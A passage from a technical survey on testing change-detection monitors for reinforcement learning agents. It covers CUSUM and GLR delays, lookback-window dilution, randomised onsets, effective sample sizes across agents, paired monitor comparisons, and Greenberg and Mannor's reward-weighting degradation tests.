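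The distribution before the change is estimated from reference data, and CUSUM is sensitive to errors in it. With 100 reference episodes, a typical error in the estimated average return is a tenth of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too high by that amount, this has the same effect as lowering k from 0.5 to 0.4, and by Siegmund's approximation the average run length drops from 1,000 to about 440. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the average run length rises to about 2,500 and detection is slower.

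Nobody knows the distribution after the change in advance, but this matters less. At an average run length of 1,000, a CUSUM tuned to a fall of one standard deviation takes about 39 episodes to detect a fall of half a standard deviation, compared with 31 for a CUSUM tuned to the smaller fall. The CUSUM tuned to the smaller fall takes 12 episodes to detect the larger one, compared with 10.5 for the CUSUM tuned to the larger fall. A tester who doesn't want to guess the size of the change can use a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test. For every possible onset, it finds the change that best fits the later data and calculates the evidence for that change. The score is the largest of these values. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, such a test has the same first-order delay as a CUSUM designed for the actual change, whatever its size. It needs more computation, because the GLR score has no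 simple update rule and the monitor must store past data. Lai's version stores only a limited window of that data.

### Whole episodes as samples

If the environment resets fully between episodes, the theory applies when each episode is treated as one sample. The theory does not require normally distributed returns, but the tabulated thresholds do, so resampling reference episodes is a safer way to set the threshold.

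For a monitor of returns, the shortest possible delay is one complete episode. If a change lowers the cheetah's return by ten standard deviations, D is 50 and the formula gives a minimum delay of 0.14 episodes, or about 140 steps. The monitor still has to wait until the episode ends at step 1,000, because there is no return before then. If gravity rises halfway through an episode, that episode's return follows neither the old distribution nor the new one.

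The formula also shows how much reducing an episode to its return can lengthen the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total reward in the first half of an episode has a standard deviation of 200, and the total in the second half is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 20. A change lowers each total by 20 points. The return falls by 40 points and has a standard deviation of 201, so D is 0.02 and the formula gives a delay of about 350 episodes. If a monitor uses the two totals separately, the first half contributes 0.005 nats to D and the second contributes 0.5, so the formula gives 14 episodes. The bound therefore applies only to the signal it was computed for, and a monitor that beats the bound for returns may be using a more informative signal.

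### Agents that go on learning

In some reinforcement learning methods, the agent itself runs change detection and responds to an alarm by switching to another policy or starting to learn from scratch, instead of alerting an engineer.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) describes such an agent for environments that switch between unknown conditions. For each condition it has met, the agent learns a separate policy and trains neural networks to predict the next observation and reward. At every step, it updates one CUSUM score for each known alternative to the current condition and one for a condition it has never met. When a score passes the threshold, the agent switches to the policy for that condition, or starts a new policy if the condition is new.

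Alegre and colleagues' tests include a HalfCheetah that must run at a target speed while headwinds, joint faults and new target speeds come and go. The threshold is 100, which in theory limits false alarms to about one in 10⁴³ steps, yet they still report that the scores crossed it only a few steps after a change. If that means five steps, the data supplied about 20 nats per step, compared with 0.5 nats per episode in the example of the falling return, so predictions of every movement can be far more informative than returns.

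The figure of 10⁴³ holds only if the networks' predictions are correct. If the agent predicts a single number and the outcome lies z predicted standard deviations away, each step adds (z² − 4)/2 to the score for a new condition. With correct predictions, z² averages 1, so the score tends to fall. If the network predicts half the true standard deviation, z² averages 4 and the score no longer tends to fall. It then reaches 100 by chance after little more than a thousand steps. Alegre and colleagues reduce this risk by switching detection on only once the networks in an ensemble largely agree.

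They judge the agent by its reward and by its regret, which is the reward lost because it adopts the right policy late. Regret differs from the return that a fixed agent loses. Suppose a change cuts the return from 4,850 to 3,000, and the best policy for the new conditions would earn 4,000. The fixed agent loses 1,850 points per episode, but the regret is 1,000 because even an immediate switch to the best policy would not recover the other 850.

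In their HalfCheetah test, the agent never distinguished the windy condition from the normal one, which would count as a missed detection. But a single policy worked in both conditions, and a separate one for wind would have earned little more reward. In another test, the conditions changed every 25 steps, and the agent earned nearly as much as an ideal agent with optimal policies and no delay. Its detection delays therefore reduced its reward only slightly, but their length can't be determined from this result.

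*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds change detection to any standard learning algorithm. At regular intervals, it runs a probing episode with random actions and uses the results only to look for changes. In the experiments, a GLR test checks the rewards and transitions recorded for each combination of state, action and step. After an alarm, the agent discards what it has learned and starts again.

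Gerogiannis and colleagues limit the probability of a false alarm over a fixed number of episodes, T, instead of the average run length. They define latency as the time within which the detector finds a change with a stated high probability, whenever the change begins. This is closer to a detection rate at a given horizon than to a mean delay. They prove that the method's regret grows at the slowest possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, if changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough.

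Minimising regret can require a long delay, because every probing episode loses reward. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and T = 50,000, the paper's formula initially schedules about one probing episode in 2,600. More frequent probing would shorten the delay, but the agent would spend more episodes acting at random.

In experiments of 50,000 episodes, their method earned more reward than all its competitors, even with an average of up to 659 changes per run. At that highest rate, the environment changes about every 76 episodes, so in an environment of the size above, most changes would be followed by another before the next probing episode. The experiments report cumulative reward but not detection delay. High reward under these conditions is not evidence of fast detection, because a learning agent can also recover from a missed change by continuing to learn.

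## When the change starts and how many runs are needed

The measured delay depends on the data a monitor already has when the change starts. If the tester switches the monitor on just as gravity increases, its lookback window fills with only changed episodes. A monitor in use has usually been running for a long time, so its window is full of normal episodes that dilute the first changed ones.

### A full window or an empty one

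Research on control charts has separate names for the two situations. The zero-state delay is the mean delay when the change is present from the first observation. For later onsets, Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, use the conditional expected delay

$$D_\tau=E_\tau[L-\tau+1\mid L\ge\tau]$$

where τ is the first changed observation and L is the observation at which the alarm comes. As τ grows, this delay settles at a fixed value for most conventional charts, the steady-state delay.

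The dilution is easy to calculate for a monitor that averages the returns of the last w episodes. Suppose the change lowers the expected return by δ standard deviations. After k changed episodes, with k no larger than w, a full window still holds w − k normal ones. The average has therefore fallen by kδ/w standard deviations. Its standard error is 1/√w, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\frac{k\delta/w}{1/\sqrt{w}}=\frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{w}}$$

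Five episodes after the change starts, the ratio is 0.71δ for a window of 50 episodes and 2.24δ for a window of 5. The long window needs 16 changed episodes to reach the ratio that the short one reaches after 5. If the long window is empty when the change starts, it contains only changed episodes, and its ratio after k of them is δ√k, which is also 2.24δ after five. Such a test therefore doesn't show how episodes from before the change dilute the long window's ratio.

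The table shows how many episodes pass before the expected fall in the average reaches three standard errors.

| Fall in expected return | 5-episode window, full at onset | 50-episode window, full at onset | 50-episode window, empty at onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | never | 43 | 36 |

If the windows are already full of unchanged episodes when the change starts, a short window is better for detecting a large fall in reward, and a long window is better for a small one. If the windows are empty at that point, the long window looks better for both. Greenberg and Mannor filled the windows with unchanged episodes first and saw the trade-off in HalfCheetah. When the action cost rose by 30%, the 5-episode window allowed fast detection, but a 10% rise was noticeable only in the 50-episode window.

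Knoth and colleagues cite the same effect for moving-average charts in general. Wong, Gan and Chang found in 2004 that, among charts with the same average run length, the one with the widest window has the shortest zero-state delay for any size of change, so a tester who relied on this measure would keep widening the window. The window width that gives the shortest steady-state delay depends on the size of the change. At an average run length of 370, Knoth and colleagues put it at 76 observations for a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, 20 for a shift of 0.6, 9 for a shift of 1 and 3 for a shift of 2.

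CUSUM's score is zero when monitoring starts, which is its worst case. A test that starts monitoring at the onset of the change therefore gives CUSUM its longest mean delay, but makes a wide moving average look better than it is.

Some methods look good only because researchers tested them on changes that were present from the start of monitoring. One is the double EWMA chart. A simple EWMA chart monitors an exponentially weighted moving average, in which the newest observation counts most. The double version averages that average again, so somewhat older observations count more than the newest. For one moderate shift, both charts have a zero-state delay of 10.7 observations when their settings are comparable, but their steady-state delays are 15.3 for the simple chart and 16.4 for the double one. The gap widens for larger shifts. A chart that averages all data since monitoring began is a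 more extreme case. If the change comes after 100 normal episodes, the first five changed episodes make up less than 5% of its data.

The unchanged stretch before the onset should therefore be at least as long as the longest lookback window. Charts that give the most weight to recent data rarely need a longer stretch. In the EWMA comparison of Knoth and colleagues, the delay hardly changed for onsets after about the thirtieth observation. A longer stretch also means excluding more runs, because more of them have a false alarm before the onset. If the tester instead restarts the monitor after each false alarm, the mean delay approaches the cyclical steady-state delay as the onset gets later. *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* (2018) distinguishes this delay from the conditional steady-state delay.

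*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) notes that the zero-state delay is still useful if changes tend to come early. This is the case when an engineer moves a robot to a new site and restarts its monitor there.

### Fixed and random onsets

Starting the change at the same point in every run can favour a monitor by accident. Suppose a monitor tests the average of each block of five episodes and raises an alarm if at least four of the five are changed. If the change starts at the beginning of a block, the delay is five episodes. If it starts one episode later, the remaining four are enough and the delay is four. If it starts two, three or four episodes into the block, the alarm comes at the end of the next block, and the delays are eight, seven and six. The average over the five positions is six episodes, but a tester who always starts the change at the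 beginning of a block would report five.

The step within an episode at which the change starts also matters. Greenberg and Mannor start every change between two episodes, but real gravity or a real motor can change at any step. They also found that the noisiest rewards in HalfCheetah come late in the episode. A change at step 700 would first affect these noisy rewards, so a monitor that tracks rewards might not react before the next episode begins.

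If the onset is fixed, a monitor can score well without using its data. For example, if every change starts at episode 21, a monitor that always raises its alarm at the end of episode 21 detects every change after one episode and has no false alarms before the onset. Testing on unchanged runs of the same total length would reveal this problem, as would randomizing the onset.

For a HalfCheetah monitor with a 50-episode window, the tester could draw the onset of the change in each run at random from all steps in episodes 51 to 100. The tester should use the same onsets for every monitor. The tester can also plot the delay against the onset's position within the episode, to see whether the delay differs greatly between positions in a way the average doesn't show.

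When failures end some episodes early, a randomly chosen start step is more likely to fall in a long episode than in a short one. This is realistic for changes that can begin at any moment, such as a motor fault. If only an operator can make the change, and only between episodes, the test should also start it at an episode boundary.

### Agents and runs

Two agents trained by the same method start from different random networks and collect different experience, so heavier gravity may ruin one simulated cheetah's gait but barely slow another. Repeated runs of one agent show how well a monitor works on that agent, but not how much the result would differ for another.

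Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent per environment and tested it in 100 blocks of episodes for each change. Mittag and colleagues also used a single trained policy. Testing a single agent is the right design for an engineer about to deploy that agent. But each of these experiments has a sample size of one for claims about all agents that a training method produces, because each trained agent counts as one independent sample.

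With several agents and several runs of each, the amount of information lies between the number of agents and the number of runs. Let a be the number of agents, r the number of runs per agent and ρ the correlation between the results of two runs of the same agent. The effective number of independent runs is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{a\,r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

For a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

| Agents | Runs per agent | Total runs | Effective runs |
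|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between the results of runs with the same agent, a detection rate of 80% from 10 agents with 10 runs each has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4 points for 100 independent runs. Ten times as many runs of the same agents would barely reduce this error, because the effective number of independent runs cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33. A tester can estimate the actual correlation from the results, but only with more than one agent.

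Part of this correlation comes from how the monitor is set up. Each agent needs its own reference data and alarm threshold. If the reference episodes are unusually good by chance, ordinary episodes look degraded, and the monitor raises alarms too easily in every run of that agent. Adding more runs of the same agent does not correct this.

Comparisons of learning algorithms have the same unit. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, treat each training run, with its own random seed, as one data point. They measure the difference between two algorithms in standard deviations of performance across training runs, and simulate how often a test finds it. For normally distributed performance, a t-test had the following power:

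| Training runs per algorithm | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2% | 15.5% | 47.3% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 28.4% | 78.8% |
| 10 | 17.9% | 56.0% | 98.7% |

To detect a difference with a probability of at least 80%, they recommend about 100 training runs per algorithm for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, 20 for a difference of 1 and 5 to 10 for a difference of 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Agarwal and colleagues that, on a benchmark of Atari games with five runs per game, a modification that only adds random noise looks like an improvement about half the time if the averages are compared without accounting for uncertainty.

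### Two monitors on the same runs

Colas and colleagues assume unpaired samples, because two algorithms train two separate sets of agents. Passive monitors can be compared on paired samples. They do not affect the agent, so the tester can record each run once and apply every monitor to it. A hard run is then hard for all the monitors, and this shared difficulty cancels out when they are compared.

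Suppose monitor A detects 90 of 100 changes and monitor B detects 80, and that for now the runs are independent.

| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A detects** | 78 | 12 |
| **A misses** | 2 | 8 |

If the tester treats the results as two separate samples, the difference of 10 points has a standard error of 5 points (√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100)). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20 points, so B may be as good as A.

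The paired calculation uses only the runs on which the monitors disagree. With b runs that only A detects, c runs that only B detects and n runs in total, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{\sqrt{12+2-1}}{100}\approx 3.6\text{ points}$$

and the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. There is also an exact test. If the two monitors were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then have a probability of 1.3%.

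Pairing does not solve the problem of correlated runs. Suppose the 100 runs come from 10 agents with 10 runs each, and that 10 of the 12 runs in which only A detects the change belong to one agent. Without that agent, each monitor detects 80 of 90 changes, so A has no advantage. The paired interval above does not account for this, because it is calculated as if the ten runs were independent.

The remedy is to resample agents instead of runs. To compare delays, the tester calculates B's delay minus A's for every run, treating a missing alarm as if it came at the evaluation horizon. The tester then draws 10 agents at random with replacement, takes all the runs of each drawn agent, and averages the differences. Repeating this several thousand times gives a set of averages, and the middle 95% of them span the confidence interval.

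With 10 agents, however, this interval is too narrow. Colas and colleagues found that the bootstrap produced far too many false positives in small samples, and they advise against using it with fewer than 50 data points. The sample size here is 10 agents, regardless of how many runs each one has. A t-interval on the agents' averages is safer. Suppose the ten agents' average differences are 6, 2, 9, −1, 4, 7, 3, 0, 5 and 5 episodes. The mean is 4, and the t-interval is 1.8 to 6.2. Resampling the same ten numbers gives roughly 2.2 to 5.8.

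A tester who compares many monitors also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Six monitors form 15 pairs, so at a 5% significance level, one monitor can easily appear better than another by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues also suggest for this case, lowers the level for each pair to 0.33%.

### A study with three runs per change

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a very small number of runs to test monitors on two agents that have to cooperate. The speaker sees the colour of the goal and sends a message to the listener, which sees the landmarks and has to move to the right one. Both agents receive the same reward.

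Each run lasted 40,000 episodes of 25 steps, and the change always came at episode 20,000. In one scenario the landmarks received new colours, and in the other the reward moved to the landmark farthest from the original goal. Each scenario had three runs with different random seeds.

Their monitor, PPR ("Patterns of Past Rewards"), first averages the last 8 episode returns. It then calculates V, a running measure of how much this average moves from one episode to the next. After each episode, the new V is β times the square of the latest movement, plus (1 − β) times the old V. They set β to 2/3, which gives the latest movement twice the weight of all earlier ones together. Finally, a method called KSWIN compares the distribution of the 10 newest values of V with a sample of earlier values from a 25-episode window, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also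 tested KSWIN directly on the averaged returns and on the raw returns.

| Monitor | Change | Mean delay in runs with an alarm (episodes) | Mean number of alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | reward | 250.7 | 10.7 |
| KSWIN on averaged returns | reward | 103.7 | 298.3 |
| KSWIN on raw returns | reward | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 |
| PPR | colours | 261.7 | 8.3 |
| KSWIN on averaged returns | colours | 52.0 | 300.3 |
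| KSWIN on raw returns | colours | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 |

The delays of 52 and 104 episodes that make KSWIN on averaged returns look fastest are not evidence that it responded to the change. It raised about 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. If these alarms came at random, the average wait for the next one would be 67 episodes even if nothing had changed. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also judge its stream of alarms too unstable to use.

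PPR's delays are harder to attribute to chance. It raised about one alarm every 1,900 episodes before the reward change and one every 2,400 before the colour change. If alarms came at random at these rates, the probability of three delays with an average as short as PPR's would be below 1% in each scenario. Its perfect detection rate is not evidence that it responds to the change, because the runs continued for 20,000 episodes afterwards. A monitor that raised alarms at random would average eight or more in that time, so it would almost certainly raise at least one.

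Three runs leave the detection delay very uncertain. For the colour change, the standard deviation across runs was 56.6 episodes, which gives a 95% t-interval from about 120 to 400 episodes. For the reward change, the standard deviation was 196.1 episodes, and the interval runs from a negative value to about 740 episodes. A delay can't be negative, so the normal approximation is inadequate for runs this few and this variable. The detection rate for the raw returns, 1 in 3, has an exact 95% interval from 1% to 91%.

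The agents were learning both before and after the change, so the results do not carry over directly to fixed agents. Returns drift while agents learn, so some alarms before episode 20,000 may have reflected real changes in the agents' behaviour. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also trained agents without any change, to compare the learning curves. Counting the alarms in those runs would have given a false alarm rate for the second half of training, but they report alarm counts only for the runs with a change.

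### Tuning on other changes

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also varied PPR's settings for the colour change, again with three runs per setting.

| Averaging window | β | Mean delay (episodes) | Mean number of alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.667 | 261.7 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 674.0 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1,100.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 141.7 | 44.3 |
| 8 | 1 | no alarm in any run | 0 |

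Shortening the window by three episodes or lengthening it by two made the mean delay 2.6 to 4.2 times as long. Lowering β led to earlier alarms, but also to five times as many alarms before the change. The settings in the first row were chosen as a good balance, and the delay reported for the colour change comes from the same three runs as this table. Because the delays vary so much, part of the chosen settings' advantage may be luck. The reward change is a better check because it used the same settings with different seeds, and PPR's mean delay there was similar.

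To estimate this selection effect, suppose five settings all have a true mean delay of 400 episodes, with a standard deviation of 200 across runs. With three runs per setting, each average has a standard error of 115 episodes, and the lowest of the five averages is expected to be about 134 episodes below the true mean. The tester would then report a delay of about 266 episodes instead of 400.

Testing on new runs of the same change would remove this bias, but the monitor would still be tuned to that change. A window length that suits a 50% rise in gravity may be too short for a slightly higher action cost. In a stricter design, researchers choose all settings on some types of change, such as gravity and action cost, and test the finished monitor on others, such as limb length and sensor noise, with agents not used in tuning.

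Every monitor also needs the same tuning effort. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) lists experimenter bias among the problems a sound experiment must address, and control charts provide a clear example. In 2005, Zhang and Chen compared the double EWMA chart with a simple one at the same smoothing constant, which determines how fast old data lose weight. For the moderate shift mentioned earlier, the zero-state delays were 10.7 observations for the double chart and 12.4 for the simple one, and they concluded that the double chart was better for small shifts. But averaging twice makes the double chart smoother at the same constant. Knoth and colleagues point out that, according to Zhang and Chen's table, the simple chart also has a delay of 10.7 when its smoothing constant is halved.

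### Averages and worst cases

When a test includes several environment changes, the ranking of monitors can depend on how the tester combines the detection rates and delays for each change. Suppose the test has five changes. Monitor C detects four of them in 100% of runs and the fifth in 20%, while monitor D detects each of the five in 80% of runs. C ranks higher by average detection rate, 84% to 80%, but lower by worst case, 20% to 80%.

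The average depends on which scenarios the tester included. Adding three scenarios similar to the four easy ones would raise C's average to 90%, even though the monitor is the same. An average is meaningful if its weights reflect how often each change occurs in use and how much it reduces the agent's return. Testers rarely know these frequencies, so they should at least show the result for each scenario next to the average.

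A worst case needs no weights, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the test set includes a change that no monitor can detect, all monitors have the same worst case. The tester can avoid this by including only changes that reduce return by more than the smallest loss that matters. Second, noise tends to make the lowest observed detection rate lower than the true one. If a monitor has a true detection rate of 80% in each of ten scenarios and the tester makes 20 independent runs of each, the lowest of the ten observed rates will be around 66% on average. Adding scenarios lowers this average further, so worst cases are comparable only between monitors tested on the same scenarios with the same number of runs.

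Robust averages can hide the most important failures. Agarwal and colleagues proposed comparing learning algorithms by the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. Suppose a monitor detects 80 of 100 changes after 5 episodes each and misses the other 20, and each miss counts as a delay of 50 episodes. The restricted mean delay is 14 episodes, but the interquartile mean is 5 because the discarded top quarter contains all the misses.

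## Tests that read only rewards

Monitors with the same false alarm rate and full lookback windows at onset still differ in how they turn recent data into a score. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) compared six ways of scoring rewards. Three are standard tests: the simple mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test. The other three are their own and use the fact that a fall in reward is easier to detect at time steps where the reward is normally steady.

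### An episode with two rewards

Suppose an episode has two steps. The rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 at the first step and 100 at the second. A change lowers both expected rewards by 2. The tester sees one episode and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the tester raises an alarm only if the score is at least 1.645 standard deviations below its average before the change.

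If the score is the sum of the rewards, it falls by 4 and has a standard deviation of √101, or 10.05. The fall is 0.40 standard deviations, so the test has a power of about 11%, compared with 5% for a test that doesn't use the data.

If the tester instead divides each reward by its variance, the weights are 1 and 0.01. The weighted sum falls by 2.02 and has a standard deviation of 1.005. The fall is 2.01 standard deviations, and the power is about 64%.

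A test that uses only the first reward also has a power of about 64%. Adding the noisy second reward at full weight cuts this to 11%, and the simple mean then needs 26 episodes to get back to 64%. Greenberg and Mannor found a similar effect in HalfCheetah, where the noisiest rewards come late in the episode. In some scenarios, the three standard tests detected more changes from the first 100 steps than from one full episode, or even ten.

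### The uniform degradation test

Real rewards within an episode are correlated, so the weights have to take account of more than the variances. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each reward on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of rewards elsewhere. If X is the column of recent rewards and **1** is a column of ones, the score of the uniform degradation test (UDT) is

$$s_{\text{unif}}=wX, \qquad w=\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}$$

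The weight of a step is the sum of its column in the inverse matrix. If rewards are independent, the weight is one over the variance of that step's reward, as in the example. The weights repeat from one complete episode to the next because episodes are independent. For an unfinished episode, the tester inverts only the part of the matrix that covers the steps so far, so the test can raise an alarm mid-episode.

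Correlation between rewards can make a weight negative. If the two rewards in the example have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1.27 and −0.05. The test then uses the second reward mainly to correct the first. When the second is high, the first was probably high by luck too, so the test subtracts a small fraction of the second. This raises the power from 64% to 71%.

Greenberg and Mannor prove that UDT is optimal under three conditions: the rewards are jointly normal, the change lowers every expected reward by the same amount ε, and the covariance matrix stays the same. Optimal means that no other test with the same significance level has more power. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best test compares how likely the data are under the two hypotheses. If μ is the column of expected rewards in the unchanged environment, and f₀ and f₁ are the probability densities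 before and after the change, then

$$\ln\frac{f_0(X)}{f_1(X)}=\varepsilon\,w(X-\mu)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The data affect this only through wX, and a lower wX is always stronger evidence that the environment has changed. The same test is therefore best for every ε, so the tester doesn't have to guess the size of the fall.

Rewards are rarely normal, so a second theorem drops that condition and reaches a weaker conclusion. As the number of episodes in the lookback window grows, UDT's power against a uniform fall is at least that of the simple mean, because a sum over many independent episodes is nearly normal whatever the distribution of the individual rewards. The theorem doesn't prove that UDT is the best possible test, and it gives little assurance for a window of only three or five episodes.

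### How much the weighting gains

Let Σ₀ be the covariance matrix of a single episode with T rewards. The sum of all its entries, V, is the variance of the episode's return. Let Q be the sum of all entries of the inverse matrix Σ₀⁻¹. The advantage over the simple mean then depends on one number:

$$G^2=\frac{Q\,V}{T^2}$$

If a uniform fall in rewards lowers the simple mean by y of its standard deviations, it lowers UDT's score by Gy of that score's standard deviations. Measured this way, both falls grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so in large samples the simple mean needs G² times as many episodes to reach the same power. In the two-step example, G² is 1.01 × 101/4, or about 25.5.

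Pendulum's variances differ by a factor of up to 100,000. If the variances in the two-step example were that unequal, G² would be about 25,000. This makes Greenberg and Mannor's claim that the new tests were often better "by orders of magnitude" plausible, provided the fall is uniform.

They also write G² as 1 plus a weighted sum of the squared differences between the eigenvalues of Σ₀, which are the variances if the rewards are independent. UDT has an advantage only if it weights some steps more than others, and it may not do so even when the eigenvalues differ. For example, two rewards with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, but UDT gives the two rewards equal weight and G is exactly 1. The weight on their squared difference must therefore be zero, although they state that all the weights in the sum are positive.

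### Hotelling's test and CUSUM

Hotelling's test, from 1931, looks for any shift in the average rewards, whether up, down or mixed. For K complete episodes with average rewards x̄ at the different time steps, and a known covariance matrix, the score is

$$H^2=K(\bar{x}-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar{x}-\mu)$$

and a high value triggers the alarm. The test uses the same covariance matrix as UDT but has to allow for chance shifts in every direction. In the two-step example, this lowers its power to 42%, compared with UDT's 64%. The gap widens with the number of rewards. If an episode had 40 rewards and UDT still had a power of 64% against a uniform fall, Hotelling's test would have about 12%.

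Hotelling's test also doesn't distinguish a fall in rewards from a rise. If both rewards in the example rose by 2, it would raise an alarm in 42% of cases, while UDT would do so in almost none.

For CUSUM, Greenberg and Mannor divide each reward by the standard deviation for its time step and use a reference value of 0.5, which is best for detecting a fall of one standard deviation per value. Each value is the average reward over a short interval, and a HalfCheetah episode has 40 of them. If a change lowers each value by 0.2 standard deviations, the CUSUM score still loses 0.3 per value on average, so it hardly responds.

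The evidence in such an episode is nevertheless strong. If the 40 values were independent, their average would fall by 1.26 times its standard deviation. A CUSUM of episode averages, with the same reference value and an average run length of 1,000 episodes, would detect this drop after about seven episodes. CUSUM's poor results may therefore be partly due to how it was set up in the experiment. Greenberg and Mannor tried other ways of scaling the rewards, which did not improve the results, but a CUSUM of UDT's weighted episode sums would have been a stronger baseline.

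### The partial and mixed tests

Some changes lower rewards only in certain parts of the episode. The partial degradation test (PDT) is meant for a fall that affects a share p of the time steps, without the tester knowing which. It calculates its score in three steps:

1. Subtract the expected reward from each recent reward and multiply the resulting column by Σ⁻¹.
2. Add up the results for the same time step across all episodes in the lookback window.
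3. Sum the lowest values, keeping a share p of the time steps.

UDT's score is the sum of all the values, apart from a constant, while PDT sums only the lowest fraction p of them. In the experiment p is 0.9, so in HalfCheetah PDT keeps the 36 lowest of 40 values. For example, if five values are −3, −1, 0.5, 2 and 10, their sum is 8.5, which looks like an improvement. With p at 0.8, PDT drops the 10 and gets −1.5. Dropping the highest values also lowers the scores of unchanged runs, but the tester accounts for this by setting the alarm threshold on scores calculated the same way.

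PDT approximates the optimal test, which would also depend on ε and would have to search every possible set of affected steps (91,390 sets if 36 of 40 steps are affected). Greenberg and Mannor prove that, for normal rewards, the power lost by skipping this search shrinks at least in proportion to ε. The guarantee is weak for large falls in reward, but they expect any reasonable test to detect those.

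The mixed degradation test (MDT) runs several tests at every test point and raises an alarm if any of them gives an extreme enough result. According to the paper's main text, these tests are the simple mean, Hotelling's test and PDT, but according to the appendix, MDT uses only the simple mean and PDT and takes the smaller of their p-values. The difference matters because Hotelling's test can detect mixed shifts that the other two miss, so anyone reusing MDT should check the published code.

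Combining tests reduces power somewhat, because each test needs a stricter threshold. In the two-step example, the weighted test and the simple mean can each be given a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The weighted test's power then falls from 64% to 52%, and the simple mean adds only two or three percentage points. With three tests at 1.67% each, the weighted test would have 45% power. The loss is small for large changes. If both rewards fall by 4, the weighted test's power drops only from 99% to 98%.

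### The experiment

Greenberg and Mannor used A2C, a standard learning algorithm, to train one agent for each of three environments: HalfCheetah, Pendulum and Humanoid. In Humanoid, a simulated person has to walk without falling.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps averaged into one value | 10 | 25 | 20 |
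| Blocks per scenario | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Episodes per block | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Changes | action cost, action noise, pole length, mass | action cost, mass, gravity | action cost, leg size |

BFAR set every test's false alarm rate at 5% per block, and each test ran with a short and a long lookback window at the same time.

The results differed by type of change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher action cost, all environments | The new tests detected it in every run, usually within a few episodes. The standard tests had very low detection rates. |
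| Noise added to the actions, Pendulum | The new tests again detected it in every run, and the standard tests did poorly. |
| Higher gravity, HalfCheetah | PDT coped better than UDT. |
| Shorter pole, Pendulum | The weighted tests raised alarms although the mean reward rose. |
| Longer pole, Pendulum | UDT and PDT were unreliable, while MDT still gave reasonable results. |

The simple mean failed to detect a higher action cost in Pendulum even when the cost tripled. The new tests were much more sensitive and, with the long window, detected even a 10% rise in action cost in HalfCheetah. Only MDT performed well in every scenario, and its results were always close to those of its best component test.

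### When the weighting fails

UDT gives most weight to a few steady time steps, so its result depends mainly on the rewards at those steps. In the two-step example, suppose a change raises the first expected reward by 0.2 and lowers the second by 10. The return falls by 9.8, but UDT's score rises by 0.2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The next table compares this change with the uniform fall, using single tests at 5% significance.

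| Test | Both rewards fall by 2, one episode | First rises by 0.2, second falls by 10, one episode | The same mixed change, 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 11% | 25% | nearly 100% |
| UDT | 64% | 4% | 1% |
| Hotelling's test | 42% | 14% | nearly 100% |

When the mean reward falls but the weighted sum rises, more data make UDT less likely to detect the fall, because the rise in the weighted sum becomes clearer. Lengthening the pole in Pendulum is a change of this kind. PDT can drop the steps where rewards improved, which helped when gravity rose in HalfCheetah, but Greenberg and Mannor report that it could not overcome the extreme differences between weights in Pendulum. MDT can still detect the fall because it includes the simple mean.

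When rewards are correlated, UDT can fail even if no reward improves. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the second reward has a negative weight, so if only that reward falls, UDT's score rises and an alarm becomes less likely.

UDT can also raise an alarm when a change makes rewards more variable without lowering their average. Suppose the threshold for a single test is 3.5 standard deviations below average. A normally distributed score falls below it in about 0.02% of tests. If the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same, the score falls below the threshold in 4% of tests. Noisy actions can make rewards more variable as well as lower, so greater variability may explain part of the perfect detection rate for action noise.

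### How fair the comparison is

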